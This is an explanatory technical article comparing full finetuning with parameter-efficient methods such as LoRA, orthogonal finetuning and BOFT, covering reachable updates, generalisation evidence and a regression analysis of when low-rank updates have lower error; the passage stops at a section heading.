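# The trade-off between expressivity and regularity in finetuning

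## What expressivity and regularity mean for a finetuning update

Finetuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been pretrained, meaning trained at length on a large, general dataset. What the network computes depends on its weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices. Finetuning changes the pretrained weights W0 to W0 + ΔW, where ΔW is called the update. Finetuning methods differ mainly in which updates they allow and how they search among them.

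Full finetuning lets every weight change freely. Parameter-efficient finetuning (PEFT) freezes W0 and trains a much smaller set of parameters. It is popular largely because it needs less hardware. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, full finetuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the same model, because training has to store gradients and other data for every weight.

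Whichever method is used, each training step moves the trainable numbers in a direction that lowers a loss, a measure of error on the training examples. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In supervised finetuning, the examples include answers to imitate, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A reward might be given for a correct final result, for instance.

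The two PEFT methods most relevant here are low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and orthogonal finetuning (OFT). LoRA adds to W0 a correction built from two thin matrices. This correction can act along only a few directions, at most as many as its rank. OFT instead multiplies W0 by a learned orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects all the neurons (weight vectors) of a layer together. This can change each neuron's direction but preserves its length and its angles to the other neurons. A later version, BOFT, builds the orthogonal matrix from sparse factors arranged in a "butterfly" pattern, so it has fewer trainable parameters.

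### The puzzle of nested solution sets

Any weight matrix that LoRA or OFT can produce is one that full finetuning can produce too. Let C be the set of updates that a constrained method allows and F the set of all updates, so that C lies inside F. For any loss L,

min of L over F ≤ min of L over C.

The best training loss that full finetuning can achieve is therefore never higher than the constrained method's. F also contains an update whose expected loss on new data is at least as low as that of the best update in C. If full finetuning does worse than the constrained method on new data, training has found a worse update than others available in F.

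With unlimited data from the task and a perfect search this could not happen, because the update with the lowest training loss would also have the lowest expected loss. A few thousand examples leave many updates that fit about equally well, and some of those fit accidents of the sample. (The search can also simply go badly. The inequality concerns the best achievable loss, and a poorly chosen learning rate can leave full finetuning well above it.)

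*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (Ma, 2026) reports finetuning runs on DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, using 5,000 images from 100 classes, a fifth of them deliberately mislabelled. Some runs trained certain attention matrices freely. Others gave the same matrices a rank-one LoRA correction, with under one per cent as many trainable weights. The rank-one runs had a lower loss on the test images, by 0.40 nats. This loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the right answer. Rank one also had the lower loss on two other image models, by 0.27 and 0.07 nats. Free training had the lower loss on a fourth image model and on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.074 and 0.061 nats.

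So the paradoxical result occurs in some cases but not all. Ma's comparison doesn't include full finetuning, because the free runs trained only the selected matrices. Wrong labels also favour any method that memorises slowly.

How a method parameterizes its update affects where training ends up, as does the set of updates it can express. Ma raised the rank until LoRA could express every update available to free training, so both procedures searched the same set. On DeiT-Tiny, LoRA's loss was still 0.09 nats higher at a shared learning rate. The gap shrank to about 0.01 when Ma froze one of LoRA's two factors at well-behaved values, which left the reachable set unchanged. Because parameterization matters in this way, the learning rate also needs to be tuned separately for each method. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was consistently about ten times that of full finetuning, so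 a comparison at one shared rate can put either method at a disadvantage.

### Three senses of "generalises worse"

The literature uses "generalisation" for at least three different things. A finetuned model may be less accurate on new examples of the task it trained on. It may have lost earlier abilities, which is called forgetting. Or it may do badly on shifted data, meaning test data from a different distribution than the finetuning data, such as photographs from another hospital or harder problems than any in the training set.

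The nested-set argument applies differently in each case. More training data should narrow a gap on new examples of the same task. It won't necessarily reduce forgetting, because the ordinary finetuning loss contains no term for old abilities. Two updates with identical loss on the new task can damage old abilities by very different amounts, and even unlimited data from the new task would not distinguish between them. The same is largely true of shifted data when the shift goes beyond what the finetuning examples cover.

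Papers do not always specify which sense they use. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced OFT, lists "generalizability preservation" among the aims of a finetuning method. The term there means that an image generator should keep the quality and diversity it had after pretraining, so it refers to avoiding forgetting.

One finetuning method can improve performance on the target task more than another while doing more damage to general abilities. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark created partly by developers of OFT and BOFT, finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and then tested it on both mathematics and general abilities such as following instructions, answering factual questions and reasoning. Full finetuning raised the mathematics score by 15.33 percentage points and lowered the general score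 by 12.74. OFT, in its best-balanced setting, raised the mathematics score by 11.63 points and lowered the general score by 2.60.

Low forgetting alone doesn't make an update good, since an update of zero causes no forgetting. In the same benchmark, Qwen kept its general score after training on medicine with VeRA, a PEFT method with very few trainable parameters, but its score on the medical questions fell by almost 18 points.

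These figures need some care because PEFT-Arena used a single learning rate for supervised finetuning across PEFT methods and ran each configuration once, as Li, Lu and Liu (2026) point out in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*. The balance between learning and forgetting is sensitive to such choices. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) swept the learning rate and ran full finetuning with the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) as in pretraining. For every LoRA checkpoint in their comparison, there was a fully finetuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Lowering the learning rate was enough to make full finetuning learn less and forget less.

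The distinction between new examples and shifted data is also less clear in practice than in theory. Huang and colleagues trained on one collection of mathematics problems and tested on others, including competition papers, so their "target" score partly measures performance under shift. Thinking Machines similarly used reinforcement learning to train on one mathematics dataset and also tested on harder problems from the AIME competition. With the best learning rate for each method, LoRA and full finetuning again progressed in nearly the same way.

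### Expressivity, and two meanings of regularity

Expressivity is how large a set of updates a method can reach. Two methods are easy to compare when one set contains the other, as with LoRA at rank eight and at rank four, or full finetuning and any other method. Low-rank LoRA and OFT are harder to compare because each can reach updates that the other cannot. The number of trainable weights is only a rough measure of expressivity. In the attention matrices that Ma adapted, LoRA at three quarters of full rank has as many trainable weights as full finetuning but still cannot reach every update.

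Regularity is the looser term. It can refer to how strongly a method restricts the update to a smaller set of simple candidates, or to how closely it keeps the finetuned model to the structure of the pretrained one. *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the BOFT paper, uses both meanings within a few lines. It first identifies expressivity with the full set of orthogonal matrices and regularity with the identity matrix. Multiplying W0 by the identity changes nothing, so regularity here means closeness to the pretrained model. The paper then uses the other meaning in claiming that the butterfly structure helps to find a smaller class of candidates.

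The size of the set an update is drawn from does not determine how far the update moves the model. A rank-one correction comes from a very small set, but the definition of LoRA does not limit the size of its entries, so the model can end up far from W0. Full finetuning draws on the largest possible set, yet with a tiny learning rate and few steps it barely moves the model.

Closeness depends on how it is measured. The usual measure is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between old and new weights, which a small learning rate tends to keep low. Qiu and colleagues argued that distance alone is inadequate and that finetuning should preserve the angles between neurons in a layer. The two measures can give very different results. For example, reversing the sign of every weight in a matrix is an orthogonal transformation, so it preserves every length and angle, but it moves the matrix by twice its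 own norm and reverses the sign of its output. Qiu and colleagues allowed for this with a variant of OFT that also limits the distance.

The evidence so far is not encouraging for the idea that preserving the angles between neurons is what helps. Li and colleagues compared six PEFT methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The four methods from the LoRA family have no orthogonality constraint, yet they changed hyperspherical energy, a summary of these angles, by less than 0.01 per cent on average in every model checked at the largest adapter sizes. Preserving the angles more closely also did not reliably reduce forgetting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the LoRA variant PiSSA disturbed the angles less than plain LoRA but caused more forgetting in every run.

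Methods also differ in how they impose regularity. A hard constraint rules out some updates entirely. For example, LoRA at rank four cannot make a change of rank five, regardless of the data. Soft regularisation, such as a penalty on large changes, a low learning rate or early stopping, allows every update but makes some harder to reach. Full finetuning has no hard constraint but always involves some soft regularisation, and the settings determine how much.

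### Underfitting, overfitting and the U-shaped curve

The usual argument for restricting a model is that a model with too much freedom fits noise. If the set of candidates is too small, the model underfits: no candidate captures the pattern in the data, and error is high on both training and test examples. As the set grows, training error falls. Test error also falls at first, but rises once the extra freedom goes into fitting noise, so its curve is U-shaped, with the minimum at some intermediate size. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the classical expectation that with more complex models or fewer examples, training error falls and the gap between training and test error grows.

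Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh define a model as overfitting if some other model has higher training error but lower test error. By this definition, a fully finetuned model is overfitting when a LoRA run fits the training set less well but does better on test data.

Ma's experiment on DeiT-Tiny, in which some training labels were wrong, shows much of the curve. Test loss was higher when Ma froze the pretrained network and trained only a new output layer than when Ma used a rank-one correction. Above rank one the loss rose, most steeply over the ranks at which the model became able to fit the wrong labels, and it peaked at rank 64, 0.53 nats above the minimum. When all the labels were correct, the loss rose only mildly. The rise with wrong labels shrank from 0.53 to 0.16 nats when Ma used a clean validation set to choose the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty that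 shrinks weights) and the stopping time for each rank. Every selected run stopped before it fitted the wrong labels, so soft regularisation was preventing much of the overfitting that a low rank prevents by restricting the update.

Beyond the peak, test loss on DeiT-Tiny no longer followed the U. It began to fall again, and kept falling at ranks well past the point where more rank stops adding new updates. This pattern, known as double descent, also appears when researchers train networks of increasing size from scratch. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites it as a reason to call "trade-off" a misnomer, arguing that a large set of candidates does no harm if training favours the simple ones. In one curve-fitting example, a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and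 an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every sample size tested. This suggests that full finetuning with the right soft preference need not do worse than a constrained method. It leaves open what that preference is, and a hard constraint that happens to match the task remains an easy way to supply one.

### Where the trade-off claim comes from

Qiu and colleagues had expressed this idea before the phrase appeared, calling orthogonal transformation "a sweet spot between flexibility and regularity". They supported this by comparing generated images. When they removed the orthogonality constraint, the finetuned model no longer produced realistic pictures. The failure is striking, but it concerns only one way of loosening one method, and it might partly reflect training settings that suited only the constrained version.

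Later work takes its wording for the trade-off between expressivity and regularity from the BOFT paper, which calls the trade-off "the key to the generalizability of model finetuning". A theorem in the paper states that BOFT is more expressive than OFT with the same block size (the size of the small rotations that make up the large one), and that a product of enough butterfly matrices can represent any orthogonal matrix. Liu, Qiu and colleagues then caution that more expressiveness does not always help, since full finetuning, "despite its universal expressiveness, often yields unsatisfactory performance". They say BOFT strikes a better balance because it enlarges the space of updates with structural priors, which are assumptions about the form of a good update built into how the method represents it.

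The paper asserts this without proving it. Its theorem covers only expressivity, not error on new data. As an intuition for why the butterfly structure should help, the paper notes that many classic transforms, including the Fourier transform, share the same pattern. In its benchmarks, BOFT does beat full finetuning on average, for instance by 89.89 to 88.25 on a set of language-understanding tasks. But BOFT differs from full finetuning in the size of its candidate set, in what it preserves of W0 and in how training moves through the set, and a difference in average score can't show which of these is responsible.

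There is also reason to doubt that full finetuning often disappoints. When Thinking Machines swept the learning rate for every condition, LoRA and full finetuning reached about the same loss on small and medium-sized datasets, but LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded the capacity of its trainable weights.

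## Which updates each method can reach

A finetuning method's formula determines which updates it can make. For a weight matrix W0 with d rows and n columns, full finetuning can add any matrix of the same shape, which takes dn trainable numbers. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size in language models with about seven billion parameters, that is 16,777,216 numbers.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA replaces W0 with

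W0 + (α/r)BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Every column of BA is a combination of the same r columns of B, so its rank is at most r. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. They start with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The constant α scales the update. With Adam, a common optimiser, changing α does roughly the same thing as changing the learning rate, so they left it untuned. The two factors contain r(d + n) trainable numbers, or 65,536 at rank 8 for the 4096 by 4096 matrix.

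A few of these numbers are redundant, because multiplying B by an invertible r by r matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. The set of updates LoRA can reach therefore has r(d + n − r) dimensions, here 65,472. B starts at zero, where changing A does not change BA, so the first step can move in only 32,768 of these dimensions. This follows from a theorem in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The other dimensions become reachable as B moves away from zero. Some variants, including PiSSA, start from a nonzero product and subtract it from the frozen weights. The update is then the difference between two rank-r products, so its rank can be as high as 2r, but no higher, whatever the starting point.

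LoRA uses low-rank updates because Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight change a task requires has low rank. They based this on earlier work, which had found that pretrained language models still learn well when training can move the weights only within a small, randomly chosen subspace. In their tests on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, even for matrices whose full rank can be 12,288. They also noted that LoRA roughly recovers the expressivity of full finetuning if it covers every matrix, r rises to the rank of the pretrained matrices, and the biases (constants added to each layer's output) are trainable.

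### Rotations

OFT multiplies instead of adding:

W = RW0, with RᵀR = I.

Its update is therefore (R − I)W0. To keep R orthogonal throughout training, Qiu and colleagues build it with the Cayley transform,

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, with Qᵀ = −Q.

Transposing R replaces Q with −Q, which gives Rᵀ = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q). All these factors commute, so they cancel in RᵀR and leave the identity. R therefore stays orthogonal however the optimiser changes the entries of Q above the diagonal. Training starts at Q = 0, where R is the identity. Q has d(d − 1)/2 free entries, or 8,386,560 when d is 4096.

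The Cayley transform produces only orthogonal matrices with determinant 1, which are rotations, so it excludes reflections. It also misses any rotation that exactly reverses some direction. For even d, one such rotation reverses the sign of every weight, though the transform can come arbitrarily close to it. Qiu and colleagues found that excluding reflections made no difference to performance.

A dense rotation still has half as many trainable numbers as full finetuning, so OFT usually makes R block-diagonal. It splits the d coordinates into groups of b and gives each group its own small rotation, for a total of ½(b − 1)d trainable numbers. With b = 16, the total is 30,720, or 120 if all the groups share one rotation. But this R cannot mix coordinates from different groups.

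### The butterfly pattern

BOFT gets around this by building R as a product of m sparse orthogonal factors, each mixing different groups of coordinates. The arrangement comes from the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that combines numbers in pairs over several stages. With eight coordinates and the smallest possible groups, it takes three factors:

| Factor | Pairs that it rotates | Inputs that can now affect coordinate 1 |
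|---|---|---|
| First | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 1, 2 |
| Second | 1–3, 2–4, 5–7, 6–8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Third | 1–5, 2–6, 3–7, 4–8 | all eight |

The first factor mixes coordinate 1 with coordinate 2, 3 with 4, and so on. The second mixes coordinate 1, which now combines inputs 1 and 2, with coordinate 3, which combines inputs 3 and 4. After the third factor, every coordinate depends on every input, so all 64 entries of the finished matrix can be nonzero. But the entries can't vary independently, because they are set by only 12 angles, one for each pair in each factor. An arbitrary rotation in eight dimensions needs 28 angles.

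Liu and colleagues write BOFT(m, b) for m factors made of b by b rotations, with ½(b − 1)dm trainable numbers for d coordinates. BOFT(1, b) is ordinary block OFT. For 4096 coordinates, BOFT(12, 2) mixes all of them with 24,576 trainable numbers, while block OFT with b = 16 uses 30,720 and mixes only 16 coordinates at a time.

Liu and colleagues left open whether the butterfly arrangement needs the fewest factors, and for larger blocks it doesn't. In *Group and Shuffle*, Gorbunov, Yudin and colleagues (2024) kept the small rotations but reordered the coordinates between factors, so that the members of one block scatter over as many new blocks as possible. Each factor then multiplies the number of coordinates that a single coordinate can reach by the block size b, while the butterfly only doubles it. For a 1024 by 1024 matrix with blocks of 32, two factors leave no entry fixed at zero, while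 the butterfly needs six. They proved that no ordering can do this with fewer factors. When b is 2, both arrangements double the reach, so BOFT(12, 2) already has the minimum number of factors.

### Sparse updates, and what the counts leave out

A sparse update changes only chosen entries of W0, so it has one trainable number for each chosen entry. The related method BitFit trains only the biases and leaves W0 unchanged. OFT is also called sparse because R is mostly zeros, but its update (R − I)W0 generally changes every entry of W0.

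For the 4096 by 4096 matrix, the counts are:

| Method | Trainable numbers | Share of full finetuning | Highest rank of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 16,777,216 | 100% | 4096 |
| OFT, dense R | 8,386,560 | 50% | 4096 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% | 8 |
| Block OFT, b = 16 | 30,720 | 0.18% | 4096 |
| BOFT(12, 2) | 24,576 | 0.15% | 4096 |
| Sparse, diagonal entries only | 4,096 | 0.02% | 4096 |

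The diagonal update has a sixteenth as many trainable parameters as LoRA and can reach 512 times the rank. But LoRA can change any entry of the matrix, while the diagonal update can only change those on the diagonal, so the diagonal update isn't more expressive overall.

A two-by-two example shows how little the updates reachable by LoRA and OFT overlap. Let W0 = diag(2, 1). Rank-one LoRA has four trainable parameters here, as many as full finetuning, and OFT has one, the rotation angle θ.

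Starting from diag(2, 1), LoRA can reach diag(3, 1) by adding 1 to the top left entry, which is a rank-one change. OFT can't, because a rotation leaves the singular values at 2 and 1, and those of diag(3, 1) are 3 and 1.

In the other direction, a quarter turn takes W0 to the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (2, 0). The update has rows (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Its determinant is 4, so its rank is 2 and LoRA can't make it. The same holds for every rotation that changes anything, since the determinant of the update is

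det(R − I) · det W0 = 2(1 − cos θ) · 2 = 4(1 − cos θ),

which is zero only at a full turn. (Reflections are different. Flipping the sign of the second row gives diag(2, −1), a rank-one change that LoRA can make and the Cayley form of OFT can't.) A sparse method that trains the two diagonal entries can reach diag(3, 2), which neither of the others can.

So a method with one trainable number reaches matrices that a method with four does not, and the number of trainable parameters alone can't measure expressivity. In larger matrices, the two families overlap. For example, a rotation confined to a single plane makes an update of rank 2, which LoRA can match at that rank. Li and colleagues show in their atlas that another method, Householder reflection adaptation, covers exactly this overlap in its usual implementation. Its updates are those that a rotation can make with rank at most r, provided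 that r is even and at most n − 2 and that W0 has full column rank.

### Theorems about expressivity

These sets describe updates to a single matrix, but a network applies many matrices in sequence, and small changes to each can add up. Zeng and Lee (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked what rank LoRA needs to make a frozen network compute exactly the same function as a target network.

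The simplest case has no nonlinearities. The frozen network multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, and the target multiplies it by a single matrix. Let E be the target matrix minus the product of the frozen ones. If every frozen matrix receives a correction of rank R, the smallest achievable error is the (RL + 1)-th singular value of E. The ranks add across layers, so the match is exact once RL is at least the rank of E. The proof requires the frozen matrices, and certain low-rank modifications of their product, to be invertible. Random matrices satisfy this with probability one.

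For fully connected networks with the ReLU nonlinearity (which sets negative values to zero), the sufficient rank is

R ≥ width × (depth of the target ÷ depth of the frozen network).

This assumes a frozen network at least as deep as the target, with a depth that is a whole multiple of it, bounded inputs and trainable biases. The proof makes the biases so large that most of the ReLUs never receive a negative input, so those layers behave linearly and the argument from the simple case applies. In a test with width 16, a two-layer target and a four-layer frozen network, the formula gives rank 8, and the measured error fell to nearly zero at that rank. Below the sufficient rank, Zeng and Lee bound the error by a sum over layers that depends on how far each target layer is from the frozen layers matched to it. A pretrained model close to the target therefore needs a lower rank.

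For transformers, the architecture of current language models, a LoRA rank of half the embedding size is enough to turn one network into another of the same size, if the weights satisfy a similar invertibility condition and the network has no skip connections. Real transformers do have skip connections. For an embedding size of 4096, the required rank is 2048, at which LoRA has 16,777,216 trainable numbers per square matrix, exactly as many as full finetuning. People typically use far lower ranks, so in practice LoRA must depend on the task needing only a small change, which the theorem can't establish.

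Zeng and Lee also give an example in which parameter count is a very poor guide to which targets a method can reach. If the first layer of a deep network with random weights is frozen and all the other layers are trained, then with probability one no setting of the trained layers reproduces a given one-layer target. LoRA can reproduce the target with about twice as many trainable parameters as the target has weights, because it can make a small correction to every layer, including the first.

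The first part of the BOFT paper's theorem, that BOFT is more expressive than OFT with the same block size, is easy to prove. Setting every factor except the first to the identity leaves block OFT. But BOFT has m times as many trainable parameters at equal block size, so the theorem's first part does not compare methods of equal size.

In the second part of the theorem, Liu and colleagues show that a product of 2(d − 1) butterfly matrices, every other one transposed, can represent any orthogonal matrix. They rely on *Kaleidoscope* (Dao, Sohoni and colleagues, 2020), which studied such alternating products. Any orthogonal matrix is, up to signs, a product of d − 1 reflections, and each reflection is a butterfly matrix times a transposed one. With d = 4096, one butterfly matrix has 24,576 angles, and the 8,190 in the product have about 201 million. That is 24 times as many parameters as a dense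 rotation needs and 12 times as many as full finetuning. The factors would also have to include reflections, which the Cayley transform excludes. So this result doesn't apply to BOFT as people use it, with a single butterfly matrix or less.

A simulation in the same paper is more informative about that version. Liu and colleagues generated random 512 by 512 orthogonal matrices and measured how closely BOFT could approximate them, averaging over ten random seeds. BOFT(9, 2), with 2,304 trainable numbers, came closer than block OFT with b = 16, which has 3,840. BOFT(6, 4), with 4,608, did about as well as BOFT(2, 16), with 7,680. In these comparisons, using more factors with smaller blocks gave similar or better approximations with fewer trainable numbers. An arbitrary rotation of this size has 130,816 degrees of freedom, so none of these settings could match a random target exactly.

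Finetuning also starts from the identity and may never need anything like a random rotation. Liu and colleagues therefore finetuned the image model DINOv2 with dense rotations and approximated the ten resulting 1024 by 1024 matrices. BOFT again had the lower error for a given number of parameters.

### What each restriction preserves

OFT's guarantee takes one line to prove. Let each column of W0 be a neuron. Then

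WᵀW = W0ᵀRᵀRW0 = W0ᵀW0.

The entries of this matrix are the inner products between neurons, so the length of each neuron and the angle between any two stay the same. The singular values don't change either. If W0 = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, then RW0 = (RU)ΣVᵀ, so only the left singular vectors can change. Block OFT also preserves the inner products computed within each group of coordinates.

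For an input x, the layer outputs Wᵀx. Under OFT this equals W0ᵀ(Rᵀx), the frozen layer applied to a rotated input. Rotation doesn't change the length of x, so inputs of a given length can produce exactly the same set of outputs as before, and finetuning changes only which input produces which output.

A rank-8 LoRA update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix instead leaves the output unchanged for every input in a subspace of 4,088 dimensions. It can change the output in any way on the remaining eight dimensions, including by making the largest singular value far larger. Merging a rank-r update into the weights and training a new one raises the maximum rank of the total change by r each time, so enough rounds of LoRA can reach any matrix. Repeated rounds of exact OFT still only rotate the weights, because a product of rotations is a rotation.

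Qiu and colleagues expected preserving angles to help for two reasons. The first was an experiment with a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, trained on pictures of flowers. When they replaced each inner product between a neuron and its input with the angle between them, the network still recovered the pictures almost perfectly, while the magnitudes alone recovered nothing useful. The second was an analogy with the Fourier transform of an image, where the phases carry most of the recognisable content. They concluded that finetuning should change the directions of neurons. Since changing every direction freely might destroy what the model had learned, they proposed turning all the neurons together.

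The flower experiment supports only the first half of this argument. It concerns the angle between a neuron and its input, which OFT changes. OFT preserves the angles between neurons, and the idea that those angles hold the model's knowledge is a separate hypothesis, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that controlling the largest singular value makes training more stable and improves generalisation. But those findings come from keeping it small during ordinary training, not from holding it at its pretrained value. Whether preserving the angles or the singular values reduces forgetting has to be measured.

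A method can also keep one of these two properties without the other. A variant of OFT multiplies each neuron by a trainable positive number, which keeps the angles between neurons but changes their lengths and, in general, the singular values. In one version of their method, Gorbunov and colleagues rotate W0 from both sides so that they can also change the right singular vectors, as LoRA can. The second rotation keeps every singular value but mixes the neurons with one another, so their lengths and angles change.

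### Approximate rotations in the scalable version

The software people run may not satisfy the guarantee exactly. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OFTv2, a faster form of OFT. The original method computed the product RW0 at every training step, which takes a lot of computation for large matrices. OFTv2 instead rotates the input and passes the result through the frozen layer, using the identity Wᵀx = W0ᵀ(Rᵀx). On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut memory use to about a third. The paper reports a speedup of up to ten times in its summary, but three times in its text on the Qwen experiment. Training Llama-2-7B on eight processors took about 15 minutes with OFTv2 and 12 with LoRA.

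Rotating the input leaves the set of reachable updates as it was. A second change does alter it slightly. The inverse in the Cayley transform is slow and can be numerically unstable, so Qiu and colleagues replace (I − Q)⁻¹ with the first terms of its series, I + Q + Q² + … + Qᵏ. Multiplying out shows that the result is

R(I − Qᵏ⁺¹),

where R is the exact rotation. The error is tiny while Q is small. If the largest singular value of Q is 0.1 and k is 3, no singular value of the weights changes by more than one part in ten thousand. The error grows quickly as Q approaches 1, and it accumulates if a user merges and restarts many times. The atlas by Li and colleagues lists this approximation, which is the default in the widely used Hugging Face PEFT library, among the implementations that don't strictly preserve singular values. The library's version of BOFT is on the list too, because it includes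 a trainable scale for each neuron.

Qiu and colleagues take the good results of OFTv2 as a sign that exact orthogonality isn't necessary. The first OFT paper, published in 2023, reported that image generation collapsed without the orthogonality constraint. These findings are compatible, since a nearly orthogonal matrix is very different from an unconstrained one. Together they suggest that the important thing is to avoid large distortions, which a soft penalty or a small learning rate might also do.

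### Is a Fourier-like pattern a useful bias?

Block OFT restricts R by ignoring most interactions between coordinates. Liu and colleagues argue that the butterfly restricts it better, because many classic transforms have the same structure. The claim about transforms is correct. *Efficient Identification of Butterfly Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2021) lists the Fourier, cosine, sine and Hadamard transforms among those that short products of butterfly matrices can express with close to the minimum memory and computing time. A block-diagonal matrix cannot express any of these four.

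Finetuning doesn't necessarily benefit from this. The Fourier transform is useful for signals whose values come in a meaningful order, such as successive moments in a recording, but the coordinates inside a neural network mostly have no such order. Liu and colleagues object to block OFT for this reason, writing that "it makes no sense" to group coordinates by their index. But the butterfly also pairs coordinates by index, matching 1 with 2, then with 3 and 5. The objection is weaker there because all the coordinates eventually mix, but it is still a reason not to treat these particular pairings as knowledge about the task.

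The classic transforms are also far from the identity, where finetuning starts. The squared distance between a rotation R and the identity is 2d − 2 tr(R), where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. This sum is zero for the Hadamard transform and close to zero for a random rotation, so the two are about equally far from the identity. Qiu and colleagues report, however, that Q usually stays near zero in finetuning. Whether a method can express the Hadamard transform is therefore a poor guide to which small rotations it can express well.

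A simpler explanation for any advantage BOFT has is that it mixes all the coordinates with few parameters. The results of Gorbunov and colleagues fit this explanation better than they fit the Fourier argument. Their reordering drops the butterfly pattern but keeps the dense mixing, and they report that two factors were enough to maintain accuracy. OFTv2 uses block-diagonal rotations instead of the butterfly, with b = 32 in the Llama-2 experiments, though Qiu and colleagues suggest butterfly factors as a way to scale further. The choice of block-diagonal rotations probably has more to do with speed than with accuracy, so it is weak evidence either way.

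The closest thing to a direct test compares BOFT(2, 8) and block OFT with b = 16 on Llama-2-7B. Two butterfly factors with blocks of 8 produce a block-diagonal matrix with blocks of 16, so block OFT can reach nearly every update that BOFT can. BOFT still scored about half a point higher on a test of general knowledge, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a helpful bias in the butterfly structure. The method with the smaller set of reachable updates did better here, but the gain was small and all the methods shared a single learning rate. The bias can't be the one that the Fourier argument describes, because this version of BOFT has only two factors. It mixes coordinates only within groups of 16 and, like block OFT, can't express a Fourier transform of the whole layer.

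## Statistical theory of when a restricted update has lower error

A restricted method can have lower error than full finetuning because it has less to estimate from the same data, so less noise gets into the update. However, it may be unable to reach the best update. Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate the size of both effects.

### A regression example

Suppose the pretrained model is a single matrix W0 with d = 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and the new task follows

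y = (W0 + Δ*)x + noise,

where Δ* is the change that the task requires. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, each output has independent noise of variance 1, and there are n = 10,000 training examples. Subtracting W0x from y leaves an ordinary regression problem with Δ* as the unknown.

Excess risk is how much a predictor's expected error on new data exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With these inputs, the excess risk of an update ΔW is ‖ΔW − Δ*‖², the sum of the squared entries of ΔW − Δ*.

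Full finetuning that runs until the training loss stops falling gives the least-squares estimate of Δ*. Each entry of the estimate has a variance of about 1/n, so the excess risk is about d²/n = 262,144/10,000, or 26. This adds about five per cent to the squared error of 512 that the noise in y contributes on new examples. Leaving the model unchanged has an excess risk of ‖Δ*‖², so full finetuning trained this way does worse than no update when ‖Δ*‖² is below about 26.

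LoRA looks for the best update of rank at most r. Here that amounts, to a good approximation, to taking the least-squares estimate and keeping only its r largest singular values. The estimate is Δ* plus a random matrix. The random part spreads over all 512 singular directions, while a low-rank Δ* occupies only a few, so the truncation removes most of the noise and little of the signal. A rank-8 matrix has r(2d − r) = 8,128 free dimensions, and the noise costs about 8,128/10,000, or 0.8. The fit also leaves out every singular value of Δ* after the eighth. If the singular values are s₁, s₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, then

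excess risk ≈ r(2d − r)/n + (sum of sⱼ² for j > r).

Full finetuning has lower risk only if the omitted sum is greater than about 25. With a million examples, the noise terms fall to 0.26 for full finetuning and 0.008 for LoRA, and the threshold falls to about 0.25. On the same task, LoRA can therefore have lower risk with a small dataset and full finetuning with a large one.

These figures are approximate. Using 1/n for the variance assumes that n is much larger than d. For Gaussian inputs, the exact excess risk of least squares is d²/(n − d − 1), or 27.6. The LoRA formula requires the first eight singular values of Δ* to be much larger than the largest singular value of the noise, which is about 2√(d/n) = 0.45. If Δ* has fewer than eight strong directions, the fit fills the remaining rank with the strongest noise directions. Each noise direction adds about 4d/n = 0.2 to the excess risk,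 twice as much as a real direction. The formula also assumes that training finds the best rank-8 fit.

Terry Ma (2026), in *LoRA Fine-Tuning as Reduced-Rank Regression in Frozen-Feature Models*, proved that the correspondence is exact when LoRA is applied to a linear output layer on a frozen network and trained with squared loss. LoRA is then the same estimator as reduced-rank regression. Ma's bound on its error has the form above, with a noise term proportional to r(p + q)/n for p inputs and q outputs, plus the omitted squared singular values. The bound supports the trade-off but does not confirm a particular break-even point, because each term carries an unspecified constant.

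Ma simulated problems with 100 inputs, 50 outputs and a required change of rank five. The error was lowest when the update's rank was near five, and it was lower there than with least squares. Ma also tried required changes in which each singular value was a fixed fraction of the one before. The best rank for the update rose from one when the fraction was 0.3 to eight when it was 0.9.

Fitted noise can also harm old abilities. If W0 was the best matrix for an earlier task with the same kind of inputs, an update ΔW raises the loss on that task by ‖ΔW‖², and the noise in a least-squares update adds about 26 to that increase. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also uses linear regression with two tasks, one to preserve and one to learn, to explain when LoRA can make a model safer without reducing its reasoning ability.

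### How plausible is a low-rank change?

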